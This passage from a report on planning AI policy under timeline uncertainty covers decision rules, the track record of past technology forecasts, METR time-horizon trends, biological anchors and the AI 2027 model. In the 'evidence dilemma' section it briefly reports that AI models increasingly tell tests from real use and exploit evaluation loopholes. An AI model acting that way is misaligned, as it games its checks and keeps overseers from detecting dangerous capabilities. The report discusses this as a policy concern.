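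Sarma and colleagues argue that even if governments should build the ability to adapt instead of betting on a date, better forecasting is useful because officials can use it to decide what to watch and when to revisit policies that make sense only on certain timelines. They give two examples: aggressive safety requirements in the near term, which assume that AI will advance quickly, and a wait-and-see approach to the workforce, which assumes that it won't. They want governments to state these assumptions explicitly, and writing down the threshold is one way to do that.

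### Good enough in most futures

Researchers who work on deep uncertainty often recommend a different rule, robust satisficing. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, describe it in two steps: ask what outcome would be good enough, then look for the option that produces such an outcome under the widest set of circumstances. Part of its appeal is political. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that advice built on predictions can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions when the uncertainty is deep, and he would have experts help people look for robust solutions instead. (In practice, analysts usually apply the idea with computers and a very large number of futures, but three futures are enough to see how it works.)

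If the cabinet accepts any loss up to 20, it builds capacity, because that option keeps the loss within that limit in two futures, while waiting and licensing each do so in one.

The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, examine two challenges to this way of choosing. The first is that it implicitly uses probabilities, which its users say they don't have. Finding the policy that passes in the most futures requires counting futures, and a simple count gives each one equal weight. Suppose an analyst divides rapid progress into three futures, depending on whether it comes from larger models, a new method or AI systems that do AI research, with the same losses in each. Licensing now passes in three futures out of five and capacity in two. The cabinet would change its policy only because the analyst had divided one future into three. To prevent this, the analyst could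 give each of the three new futures a third of the original future's weight, but such weights are hard to distinguish from probabilities.

Advocates of robust satisficing can fall back on counting sets of probabilities instead of futures. Philosophers often model an uncertain person as a committee whose members each have definite probabilities, and a cabinet is close to being such a committee. Suppose twelve ministers put the chance of rapid progress at 5, 10, 15 per cent and so on up to 60. One rule permits any policy that is best on at least one minister's probabilities, which allows both capacity and licensing. A stricter rule permits only a policy that is best on every minister's probabilities, and no policy is. A third rule takes the worst expected loss that any minister assigns to each policy and chooses the policy for which it is smallest. This favours licensing, by 31.9 to 34.4, and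 those two numbers come from the ministers at 5 and 60 per cent. The other ten could change their probabilities to almost anything in between without affecting the result. Mogensen and Thorstad think rules like this give extreme views too much power, and this is the best argument for robust satisficing, under which every minister's view counts.

But the count may turn into a probability again. The statistician Leonard Savage objected that someone who assigns probabilities to rival probabilities can average them. If each minister is equally likely to be right, their estimates average to a 32.5 per cent chance of rapid progress, which gives the cabinet a single agreed probability.

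Mogensen and Thorstad reply on the advocates' behalf that the evidence may be too thin to support any exact probability. In that case, none of the ministers' figures is the correct one, the spread of figures is itself the right response to the evidence, and counting ministers involves no judgement about who is likely to be right. They aren't sure that people will find this persuasive, and they note that researchers in the field often call the probabilities "unknown", as if there were a correct figure that nobody has found. The reply also doesn't help anyone who counts futures directly, since exactly one of those will happen. The charge therefore seems to hold in most practical cases. It hardly rules out the method for a government, though, because a cabinet can publish its weights and let people argue with them, which is better than leaving them implicit in the way an analyst laid out a table.

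The other challenge is to explain why a policy should be good enough instead of as good as possible. In their 2003 book, Lempert and colleagues call a strategy robust if it has small regret over a wide range of plausible futures, but Mogensen and Thorstad could find no account of how small the regret has to be. The choice of limit can change which policy wins, even when the evidence about AI stays the same. Suppose the twelve ministers each approve any policy whose expected loss is at most 29. Capacity gets nine votes and licensing seven. Raising the limit to 32 gives licensing all twelve votes and capacity ten.

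The economist Herbert Simon's classic defence of settling for good enough is that searching for something better takes time and effort, so a sensible person stops at the first satisfactory option. Mogensen and Thorstad think this defence doesn't apply when all the options are already known and only have to be compared. Robust satisficing could even permit a policy that is worse than another in every future, so long as both are satisfactory. To avoid this, they suggest treating robust satisficing as a minimum requirement and choosing among the policies that meet it on other grounds.

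They find a better defence in the theory of voting. When everyone votes for a single favourite, similar candidates split the vote. In their example, 60 per cent of voters prefer a climate policy that mixes taxes and subsidies, and 40 per cent prefer taxes alone. If the ballot includes two versions of the mixture, each may get 30 per cent, and taxes alone would win. With approval voting, where people vote for every option they find acceptable, most supporters of one mixture would vote for the other too, and a mixture would still win. A rule that counts how many probability estimates make a policy acceptable has the same advantage over a rule that counts how many make it the best. This matters because officials can divide any proposal into as many versions as they like.

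The defence works only if "acceptable" means the same thing regardless of the other options, but a policy's regret depends on those options. Suppose a legislator introduces a bill for a moratorium on AI development, with losses of 90, 70 and 5, that has no chance of passing. The moratorium's largest regret is 90, so the regret rule would not choose it. But it would be the best policy under rapid progress, so including it raises capacity's largest regret from 30 to 45. Licensing's largest regret stays at 40, so the government switches from capacity to licensing.

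For this reason Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed limit on losses to a limit on regret, especially where the aim is to avoid catastrophe. In the original table, licensing is the only policy that stays within a fixed loss limit of 40 in every future, while capacity is the only one that stays within a regret limit of 30. They concede that one of the other voting methods, some of which have no threshold of acceptability, may be better than approval voting, and they call this the strongest obstacle to justifying a rule that combines robustness with "good enough".

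These methods can't yet be judged by their results. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) point out that the methods are young, that they are meant for decisions with very long-run effects, and that existing studies look at how officials use and perceive them, not at how the decisions turned out. A government that adopts robust satisficing today therefore does so because it finds the reasoning appealing.

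### The asymmetry of costs

Many people who want early action on AI think most of this analysis is unnecessary. They argue that under-preparing for advanced AI would be far worse than over-preparing, so governments should plan for it to arrive soon even if they doubt it will.

Sarma and colleagues set out the argument for preparing early and the reply to it. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards, regulation may become chaotic, and countries with more coherent strategies may pull ahead. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, a government that began preparing in the 2020s has apparently lost little, because its evaluators, technical staff and monitoring systems are useful anyway.

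One reply is that money and skilled people devoted to speculative dangers can't deal with present problems or speed up useful applications. Premature regulation can also entrench incumbents and discourage research. Sarma and colleagues add that officials tend to underrate the downsides of precaution because these are spread out and arrive late, whereas a disaster is vivid and people can trace it to a failure to prepare. (Elected officials may have the opposite bias, since they bear the burden of preparation now and a successor may get the credit.) Finally, an argument from asymmetry can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending, because its user can always point to a possible catastrophe.

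These two cases are mostly about different policies, so they conflict less than they seem to. The downside in the first is setting up a testing institute too early, while the downsides in the second are mainly those of regulation. In the table, moving from waiting to capacity makes the outcome 10 units worse if progress is slow and 50 units better if it is rapid. This asymmetry disappears in the move from capacity to licensing, which makes the outcome 30 units worse if progress is slow and 30 units better if it is rapid. Anyone who uses the asymmetry argument to support licensing therefore has to show that it still holds there.

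One way to restore it is to assume a bigger catastrophe. If capacity leaves a loss of 5,000 under rapid progress, and licensing still keeps the loss to 20, the threshold for licensing drops from 42 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. Almost any estimate then exceeds the threshold, including the contested ones for AI catastrophe, which is the abuse that critics complain of. But the calculation also assumes that a licensing law would prevent nearly all of the harm. If the law reduced the loss only to 4,500, the threshold would be about 4 per cent. Critics can therefore accept that a catastrophe is possible and still ask what share of the harm the proposed policy would prevent, and supporters of costly measures should answer that question.

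Sarma and colleagues resolve the dispute by looking for actions that are valuable across scenarios. For security policy, they accept a version of the asymmetry. They would have governments assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because a dangerous capability nobody was ready for would be much worse than an evaluation programme that turned out to be premature. This is the same comparison between waiting and capacity, and it seems right, but it doesn't support a general rule of assuming the worst.

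### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems gain new abilities quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work or do harm if they act too early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. The report makes no policy recommendations, including about which of these risks to accept.

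After testing their new models in 2025, several developers could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards, which they judged worthwhile without needing an agreed probability, much as a cabinet might judge a testing institute worth funding. Withholding the models altogether would have required a stronger case.

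The payoff table leaves out learning along the way, and including it changes the result. Suppose a testing institute notices rapid progress early enough for the government to introduce licensing while it still helps, and this cuts capacity's loss under rapid progress from 50 to 35. Capacity now has the smallest maximum loss as well as the smallest maximum regret, and the threshold for licensing at the outset rises from 42 to about 59 per cent. The ministers at 45, 50 and 55 per cent, who should have voted for licensing under the original table, can now join the majority.

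An institute may not be able to give such a warning. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. They also find that performance in tests does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. If the institute misses the danger, the loss stays at 50 and the threshold at 42 per cent. A cabinet that chooses capacity because it can always tighten the rules later is therefore forecasting that its testers will see the danger in time and that parliament will act on what they find.

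## How past long-range technology forecasts turned out

In 1967 Herman Kahn, the former RAND analyst who gave scenarios their name, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Researchers have since counted how many forecasts came true in that list and in several other long-range collections whose deadlines have passed. Their results range from 14 to 89 per cent, and much of the variation comes from differences in how they scored the forecasts.

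### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities judge Kahn and Wiener's list of a hundred forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, explains that each expert independently gave every forecast a 1 if it was remarkable and had come true, 2 if it was good and had come true, 3 if it might still happen, 4 if it was plainly wrong and 5 if it was absurd. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 passed. The best-rated forecasts included business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, while the worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

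When the ratings are averaged, a forecast that five of eight judges think came true can fail, while one that only four think came true passes. Four ratings of "remarkable" and four of "hasn't happened yet" average exactly 2, which is a pass. Five ratings of "good" and three of "hasn't happened yet" average about 2.4, which is a fail.

The futurist Andy Hines later scored the same list on his own and found that 49 per cent of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000 and that another 25 per cent were close. The forecasts' success rate could therefore be 49 or 74 per cent, depending on whether near misses count.

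Kahn and Wiener were much more confident than these results justify. They wrote that they would "probably agree" with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on the list, and Muehlhauser thinks they meant that about that many would come true. His evidence is a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That allows odds of up to 5 to 1, or 83 per cent, so they must have put the main hundred higher still. If they gave each one a 90 per cent chance and 45 came true, their Brier score would be 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering "50 per cent" every time. Even at 65 per cent each, they would have scored 0.29. (They also wrote that the book did not try to predict any particular aspect of the future. A reader in 1967 could be forgiven for missing this.)

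Accuracy also varied widely between fields. Albright reports that about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with 50 per cent or less in each of the other eight fields. He attributes the difference to the steady rise in computing's capabilities and the fall in its costs, both of which were already under way in 1967 and continued.

The economist John Kay argues in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that anyone who had projected past rates of change forward from 1966 would have expected far too much of materials, transport and medicines, but too little of electronics. The field with the best forecasting record therefore also moved faster than people expected. A yes-or-no score can't show this, because the forecast "pervasive business use of computers" is correct whether computers merely became common in offices or transformed them.

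### Forecasts scored by date

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), a team working for the US Defense Department, used a stricter test in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They checked whether the events in about 300 technology forecasts happened close to their predicted dates. They allowed an error of 30 per cent of the forecast's length in either direction, so an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. About 38 or 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, compared with only 14 per cent of longer-range forecasts.

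Long-range forecasts did badly even though the scoring rule allows them larger errors. A two-year forecast can be off by about seven months and still count as correct, while a twenty-year forecast can be off by six years. If the same margin applied to every forecast, the gap in accuracy between short- and long-range forecasts would probably have been wider.

Fye and colleagues examined nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and how far ahead a forecast looked had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Forecasts from quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were the most accurate. But the events that experts predicted were the most likely to have happened at some point, which suggests that expert judgment is better for predicting whether something will happen, while extending trends is better for predicting when. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech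 Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the team later checked 1,055 forecasts and again found that forecasts were more accurate when they used numerical trends rather than opinion and when they covered shorter periods.

Carie Mullins, a member of that team, then applied the same approach to forecasts looking at least ten years ahead, including some about population, energy and the economy. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) analysed 423 of them from 16 documents. Trend analysis again did better than expert opinion, and economic forecasts did worst. Forecasts of more than twenty years were no less accurate than forecasts of ten. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because a study that starts at ten years can't detect a decline in accuracy that happens before then. The two studies also covered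 different subjects. Many of the adults of 2000 were already alive when demographers predicted their number, an advantage technology forecasters don't have.

Both studies found that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too late as too early. However, Mullins defines error as the gap between the predicted and actual dates, which excludes events that never happened. Every forecast of those events was too optimistic, so long-range forecasts may still have an optimistic bias.

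### Forecasts of war in 2020

Forecasts of military technology scored highest. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five writers of the 1990s, including a novelist. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed, giving partial credit if it partly existed. A technology counted if anyone in the world had shown a working system in tests, put it on sale or used it in the field, even experimentally.

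The average score was 0.76, with 81 per cent of forecasts at least half right and 89 per cent pointing to a promising area of current research. The 89 per cent figure is weak evidence of foresight, since an army that reads such forecasts may fund the research they recommend. Both authors worked for the Army's research laboratory, and they themselves settled disagreements between the assessors.

Forecasts about information technology were more accurate here too. Those about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems had an average accuracy score of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. Kott and Perconti calculate that chance alone would rarely produce such a gap.

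They compare their average with that of an older exercise on mental health care. In 1981, its organisers described 18 developments and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. By 2011, 13 of the 18 predictions (72 per cent) had proved correct. Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so this is modest evidence of skill.

| Forecasts | Number | Years ahead | What counted as right | Share right |
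|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's list, scored by Albright | 100 | 33 | An average rating of 2 or better from eight judges | About 45% |
| Technology forecasts, Fye and colleagues | About 300 in all | Up to 10 | The event came within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% |
| The same study | | 11 or more | The same | 14% |
| Military technology, Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20–30 | A working system or product existed, with partial credit | 76% |
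| Mental health care | 18 | 30 | The development did or didn't happen, as predicted | 72% |

### How the scoring decides the result

The first forecast on Kahn and Wiener's list shows how much a forecast's score depends on the scorer. They predicted "multiple applications" for lasers and masers (the microwave equivalent of lasers) and named eight: sensing, measuring, communication, cutting, welding, power transmission, illumination and destruction for defence.

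| Rule | Result in 2000 |
|---|---|
| Lenient: several of the applications are in use | Right |
| Partial credit: one eighth for each application in routine use | About 0.75 at most |
| Strict: all eight are in routine use | Wrong |

By 2000, factories used lasers to cut and weld, and telephone companies used them to send calls through glass fibres. But nobody routinely transmitted power by laser, and armies didn't have laser weapons in regular service. One late-1990s forecast in Kott and Perconti's collection was that aircraft and ground vehicles still wouldn't have such weapons by 2020. Albright's judges evidently took the lenient view, because they put the 1967 laser forecast among the best four on the list. It was also a fairly safe prediction, since engineers were already using lasers to measure and drill.

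Judges who know what happened tend to read a vague phrase in a way that makes it true. A judge reading "multiple applications" in 2002 will remember CD players and supermarket scanners, although neither is on the list. Kott and Perconti concede that their assessors had to guess what the writers of the 1990s meant, and that other assessors may have guessed differently.

How a study treats dates matters just as much. Suppose someone predicted in 1990 that a technology would exist in 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as right, because the technology existed by the deadline. Fye's team would count it as wrong, because 2005 is more than nine years (30 per cent of the forecast's 30-year span) from 2020. If the technology appeared in 2026 instead, both would reverse their verdicts. A 1972 forecast said that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per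 million by 2000. The level was about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 around 2005, so the forecast missed its date but fell within the 30 per cent allowance.

This explains part of the difference between 14 and 76 per cent. The two studies also hardly overlap in how far ahead their forecasts looked, because Fye's team excluded forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers. The military set also includes nearly opposite forecasts, which together were almost certain to score about half marks. Two of the writers expected an airborne laser that could destroy enemy aircraft, while a third expected no laser weapons on aircraft at all.

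Scorers can only judge the forecasts they find, and people are more likely to remember and reprint the good ones. The press celebrated Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions for 2014 as highly accurate, but Kott and Perconti know of no systematic scoring of them. They also note that their study and similar ones don't penalise forecasters for missing something important. For example, a forecaster who correctly predicted ten minor weapons in 1990 but didn't mention the internet would get a perfect score.

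### Why so few usable records exist

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, wanted to know how far it could rely on long-range forecasts, so it had Muehlhauser review their record and paid for Mullins's study. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) concluded that it is difficult to learn much from past exercises. He lists seven obstacles, and the studies provide evidence for most of them.

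His first complaint is vagueness. One forecast from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 but didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast would be. Yet Mullins rejected only eight of the 769 forecasts she extracted, some because they used words such as "perhaps". That count understates the problem, because her team looked for specific statements and used a standard dictionary to interpret the rest.

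Finding out what happened was harder. Mullins could verify only 435 of the 761 forecasts that were clear enough to assess. Even the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 required guesswork, because the two available sources disagreed and one of them started at age 15. The missing outcomes may also make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because inventions that arrive are recorded in product launches and news stories, while those that never arrive may leave no record. If all the unverified forecasts had failed, the true success rate would be more than two-fifths lower than the rate among the verified ones.

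Old forecasts rarely include probabilities, so it is usually impossible to tell whether the forecasters were overconfident. Kahn and Wiener's forecasts are a partial exception. Kott and Perconti removed the qualifications they found in forecasts, turning "it is possible, if research succeeds" into "it will be available by 2020". This made the statements easier to score, but also stronger than what the forecasters had claimed.

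We also don't know how hard the forecasts were. Nobody in 1967 asked a group of ordinary engineers about the same hundred innovations, so we can't say whether 45 per cent was a good score. Fye's team and Mullins compared the forecasts they studied with random guesses, but Muehlhauser doesn't find those comparisons convincing. Few of the forecasters had much reason to try hard, because the organisers of even the best-known exercises apparently never went back to check the results. People who expected to be scored might have done better. Philip Tetlock's forecasters knew they would be scored, but few of their ten-year questions had come due when he published his main results.

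Quantitative methods may also have done better because they were used on easier questions. Forecasters extend trend lines where they have data and ask experts where they don't. If subjects with good data are also more predictable, trend lines will beat experts even if neither method is better. Only an experiment that applied both methods to the same questions could separate the two explanations, and none of these studies did that.

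The last obstacle Muehlhauser identifies is that old forecasts may not resemble the ones a decision-maker needs today, which for AI is another instance of the reference-class problem.

Overall hit rates mean little unless the reader knows the scoring rule. Comparisons within a study are more informative, because the same judges scored all the forecasts under the same rule. Fye's team, Albright, and Kott and Perconti studied three separate collections, and each found that forecasts about computing or information did better than others. Those forecasts may have been easier, which would be a reason to give the forecasters less credit, but an official deciding which claims to plan around mostly wants to know which kinds tend to come true.

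### Predictions of AI's own arrival

Forecasts of AI progress have a worse record than forecasts about computing as a whole. Citing work by Stuart Armstrong and others, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) say in *Forecasting AI Progress* that most earlier attempts have not been very effective. They suspect that the choice of target was the reason. Most of those forecasts were about machine intelligence in general, and there is no scale for measuring progress towards it.

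Their counterexample is chess. In the 1995 edition of a well-known textbook, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. The line reached the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, the year a computer beat him. But this was a two-year forecast based on thirty years of data about a game with an official rating system. It shows that a trend in a specific ability can be dependable, but it is weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive.

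Those dates are also unusually hard to score. Suppose ten people in 1970 predicted human-level AI for 1980, 1990 and so on up to 2070. If it still hasn't arrived at the end of 2026, the five whose dates have passed are all wrong, and the success rate so far is zero, even if one of the other five later turns out to be exactly right. Under the 30 per cent rule, the person who said 2020 couldn't be marked wrong until 2035. A long list of failed predictions is therefore good evidence against the people who made them, but fairly weak evidence about anyone who gives a later date.

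### Which kinds of claim held up

Forecasts about the direction of change had the best record, if only because they are the easiest to get right. Forecasts that something would be technically possible by a distant date also did fairly well, especially in information technology. Forecasts of when something would happen did much worse, even allowing for errors of several years.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions from that period with what followed. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions about the social effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about technological change. One reason is that people may not want what engineers can build. Kay observes that automated grocery and department stores were technically feasible by 1998, but that shoppers did not want them.

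Wise also found that specialists in a subject did no better than other people, and that general technical knowledge helped only a little. A minister therefore can't count on finding an expert who can predict when AI might cause mass unemployment. She has better grounds for preparing tests of an ability that seems likely to arrive eventually, since that plan depends only on getting the direction and feasibility right, not the timing.

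None of the technologies in this record did a large share of its own research. Computing came closest, because cheaper computers let more people experiment and contribute, and Albright thinks this feedback helped to keep the trends going. Forecasts can evidently be good despite some feedback, at least when it keeps the rate of improvement steady.

Forecasts of AI may be wrong about timing because AI can change the pace of AI research. Suppose an ability is twenty years away at the present pace, and after five years AI systems double the speed of research. The remaining fifteen years then take seven and a half, and the ability arrives after twelve and a half years, too early to count as correct even under the 30 per cent rule. If research slows to half speed instead, the ability arrives after thirty-five years. A forecast that the ability is feasible would be right in both cases, and a forecast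 of "within twenty years" would be right in the first. But in that case, a government that had planned for year twenty would be seven and a half years late.

An official could notice such a change by tracking the share of AI research that AI systems do themselves. Sarma and colleagues call this the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains, and recommend that governments revise any plan that assumes a long timeline if the share passes 50 per cent. AI companies are best placed to measure it, but they have commercial reasons not to disclose it.

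## Trend lines and models checked against later data

Forecasters can test some methods without waiting for the future. They give a method only the data that existed in, say, 1980, use it to forecast 1990, and compare the forecast with what happened. This test, called a hindcast, avoids several problems with old lists of predictions. The forecasts are numbers, so nobody has to interpret vague phrases, and researchers can score thousands of them under one rule.

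### Cost trends in 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and polystyrene. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen at a statistically significant rate. For each one, they used six consecutive years of data to forecast costs in the following years, then moved the starting point forward by a year and repeated the process. This gave them 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead.

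They modelled costs as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock of typical size K. Shocks are permanent in this model. If a shortage makes solar panels 10 per cent more expensive this year, the forecast for next year starts from the higher price. A conventional trend line treats the shortage as temporary, so the forecast price returns to the line. The random walk gave more accurate forecasts than the trend line on average, especially over short periods.

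To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond took the latest cost and assumed that the average yearly change over the past m years would continue. The forecast can go wrong because new shocks accumulate, and because old shocks distorted the estimate of the average. Their formula for the expected squared error, measured in units of K², combines the two:

E[(error/K)²] = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

For a forecast τ years ahead, new shocks contribute τ and the error in the estimated slope contributes τ²/m. The fraction in front accounts for having to estimate K from the same short record. Taking the square root gives the typical error as a multiple of one year's noise.

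| Years ahead | Record of 5 yearly changes | Record of 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

Once a forecast looks further ahead than the record goes back, the uncertain slope does more damage than the new shocks.

The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts, because good and bad years tend to cluster. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each year's shock carry over into the next, and the corrected formula matched the errors well for forecasts up to 20 years ahead. They chose the size of the carry-over to fit the errors, which makes the match weaker evidence for the model. The way errors grew as forecasts looked further ahead is stronger evidence, because adjusting one number couldn't easily have fitted all twenty horizons if the model were badly wrong.

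The method produces a range of outcomes with probabilities. Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and their price had been falling by about 10 per cent a year. Continuing that trend gives a price of about 15 cents in 2030, but Farmer and Lafond also estimated a 5 per cent chance that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013.

The test included only technologies whose costs fell over their full record, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have known. Nuclear power was excluded because its costs had risen, though someone forecasting in 1970 might well have included it. Progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast beyond about eleven years, although few of the records were long enough to test this. Even so, no AI forecast has undergone a test nearly as demanding.

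### METR's time horizons

The closest equivalent for AI is the trend in time horizons, which METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has traced back to 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic released in November 2025, could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 320 minutes. The horizon had doubled every 196.5 days counting models from 2019 on, every 130.8 days counting from 2023, and every 88.6 days counting from 2024.

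Two more years of growth would take the horizon to about 70 hours on the slowest of these trends, 255 on the middle one and 1,600 on the fastest, all based on the same table of results. A system at the low end could do tasks that take a person just under two working weeks, and one at the high end could do tasks that take forty.

Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used longer records, which gives some reason to prefer the slowest trend. In a random walk, the estimated slope depends only on the first and last values, so the many models released since 2024 provide only two years of evidence about the slope. But a longer record is better only if the underlying process hasn't changed, and AI companies have changed how they train models. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, attributes the recent fast pace to rapidly growing spending on reinforcement learning,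 in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. The post forecasts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

Two later models provide a small test. The table starts from 320 minutes in November 2025 and shows what each trend implied, in hours.

| Date | 196.5-day doubling | 130.8-day doubling | 88.6-day doubling | Measured |
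|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 7 | 8 | 9 | About 12 |
| April 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview) | 9 | 11 | 15 | At least 16 |
| November 2027 | 70 | 255 | 1,600 | |

The fastest trend was the most accurate, but it was still too slow. A METR employee wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that forecasts made a month earlier already felt much too conservative.

This result supports the idea that horizons would keep growing quickly, but it covers less than five months and doesn't firmly rule out the slow trend. METR's 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. If the true value was near the top of that range, horizons could have reached 16 hours by April even with slow growth.

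METR has also changed its measurements. The January update replaced or revised many of the tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 per cent and cut one version of GPT-4's by 57 per cent. These changes alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) then reported a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. Farmer and Lafond had a similar problem with televisions, which improved so much that prices from 1950 and 1970 aren't for the same product.

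The measurement is now close to its limit. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June it published figures for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but said they were not robust. There are too few long tasks, and of the 31 that last eight hours or more, METR had measured how long people take on only 5 and estimated the rest. Unless METR builds a harder set of tasks, nobody will be able to tell in November 2027 whether 70 or 1,600 hours was the better forecast.

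Farmer and Lafond found that costs that fell faster were also more erratic. If the same relationship held for time horizons, a two-year forecast based on six years of data would typically be too high or too low by a factor of about eight. This is only a rough guide, because horizons have grown faster than any cost in their data fell, and the horizon trend has so far looked smoother than the relationship would predict. But a testing agency would be wise to plan for a range at least this wide.

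### Biological anchors

To get a date for transformative AI from a trend in time horizons, somebody has to decide how long a horizon would be enough. In a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, the researcher Ajeya Cotra instead used the computing power needed to train such a system. Her model became known as "biological anchors" because it estimates that computing power through comparisons with living things.

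Cotra's central estimate was that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. She then considered six ways, called anchors, to estimate the computation needed for training. The lowest anchor is the computation one brain does between birth and adulthood, roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second for a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ operations. The highest is the computation all nervous systems did during evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. Three others assume a neural network about the size of the brain and differ in how long it must act before it gets feedback on its performance, from seconds to years. The last uses the size of the human genome to estimate how many parameters the network needs.

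Cotra weighted each anchor and set aside some probability that none of them would be enough. She then projected how fast computing would get cheaper, how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation required, and how much somebody would spend on a single training run. Transformative AI becomes affordable once that spending can buy the required computation. Her median date for this was around 2050.

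The date depends heavily on the choice of anchor and the speed of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years and that better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three. Under these assumptions, once spending levels off, a tenfold larger requirement delays the date by about four years. The lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so the choice between them can move the date by decades. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms were halving the computation needed for language models about every eight months. At that rate, a tenfold larger requirement delays the date by less than two years.

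In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040. Her reasons included a less demanding definition of transformative AI, more confidence that training on short tasks would be enough, and continued progress from larger models. Changing the definition changes the date without any new evidence about how fast AI is improving.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected forecasts based on the brain's use of computation in 2021. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the brain's consumption is almost no guide to what an AI would need. He also pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison in the 1980s to predict human-level machines by about 2010. His argument seems a good objection to any precise date, though the model can still be used to see which assumptions a date depends on.

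Later data can test the inputs. Cotra's assumptions imply that the computation used in the largest training run slightly less than doubles each year after 2025, whereas Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If the historical rate continues for three more years, the largest run will be roughly ten to twenty times bigger than she assumed. But no data can show which anchor is right until somebody builds a transformative system. Even then, the computation used to train it would show only that the larger amounts implied by the higher anchors were unnecessary.

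Models that build on this approach are just as sensitive to their inputs. Tom Davidson extended it to include the effect of AI on AI research. The forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland later said that correcting some of his key parameters moves his model's median forecast from around 2040 to around 2030.

### AI 2027 and its timelines model

Kokotajlo and Lifland work at the AI Futures Project, a research group that published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario describes, month by month, how AI systems might take over AI research and become superintelligent in 2027. None of its authors considered 2027 the median date, but they published a quantitative model to show that that date was plausible.

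The model forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineers at an AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. Its simpler version extends METR's trend in the time horizon, here the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. The horizon starts at 15 minutes, and its first doubling takes four and a half months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years of work, while his colleague Nikola Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough. The model also assumes that AI speeds up research before the superhuman coder arrives.

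The forecasters gave about a 40 per cent probability to ordinary exponential growth and about 40 per cent to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. On the superexponential curve, successive doublings take 4.5 months, 4.05, 3.65 and so on. Their total never exceeds 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite within four years.

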